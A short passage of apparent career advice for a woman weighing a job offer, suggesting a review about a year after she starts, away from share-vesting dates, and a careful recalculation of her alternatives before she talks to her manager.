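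Finally, she should schedule a review for perhaps a year after she starts, but not in the weeks before she is due to receive more shares. At the review, she can ask whether she would accept the same offer today. She may find reasons to stay, since the company would by then be losing someone who understands its systems, and her replacement factor may be well above 0.30. She should recalculate the alternatives as carefully as her current job, and send the result to whoever holds her list of conditions before she discusses it with her manager.
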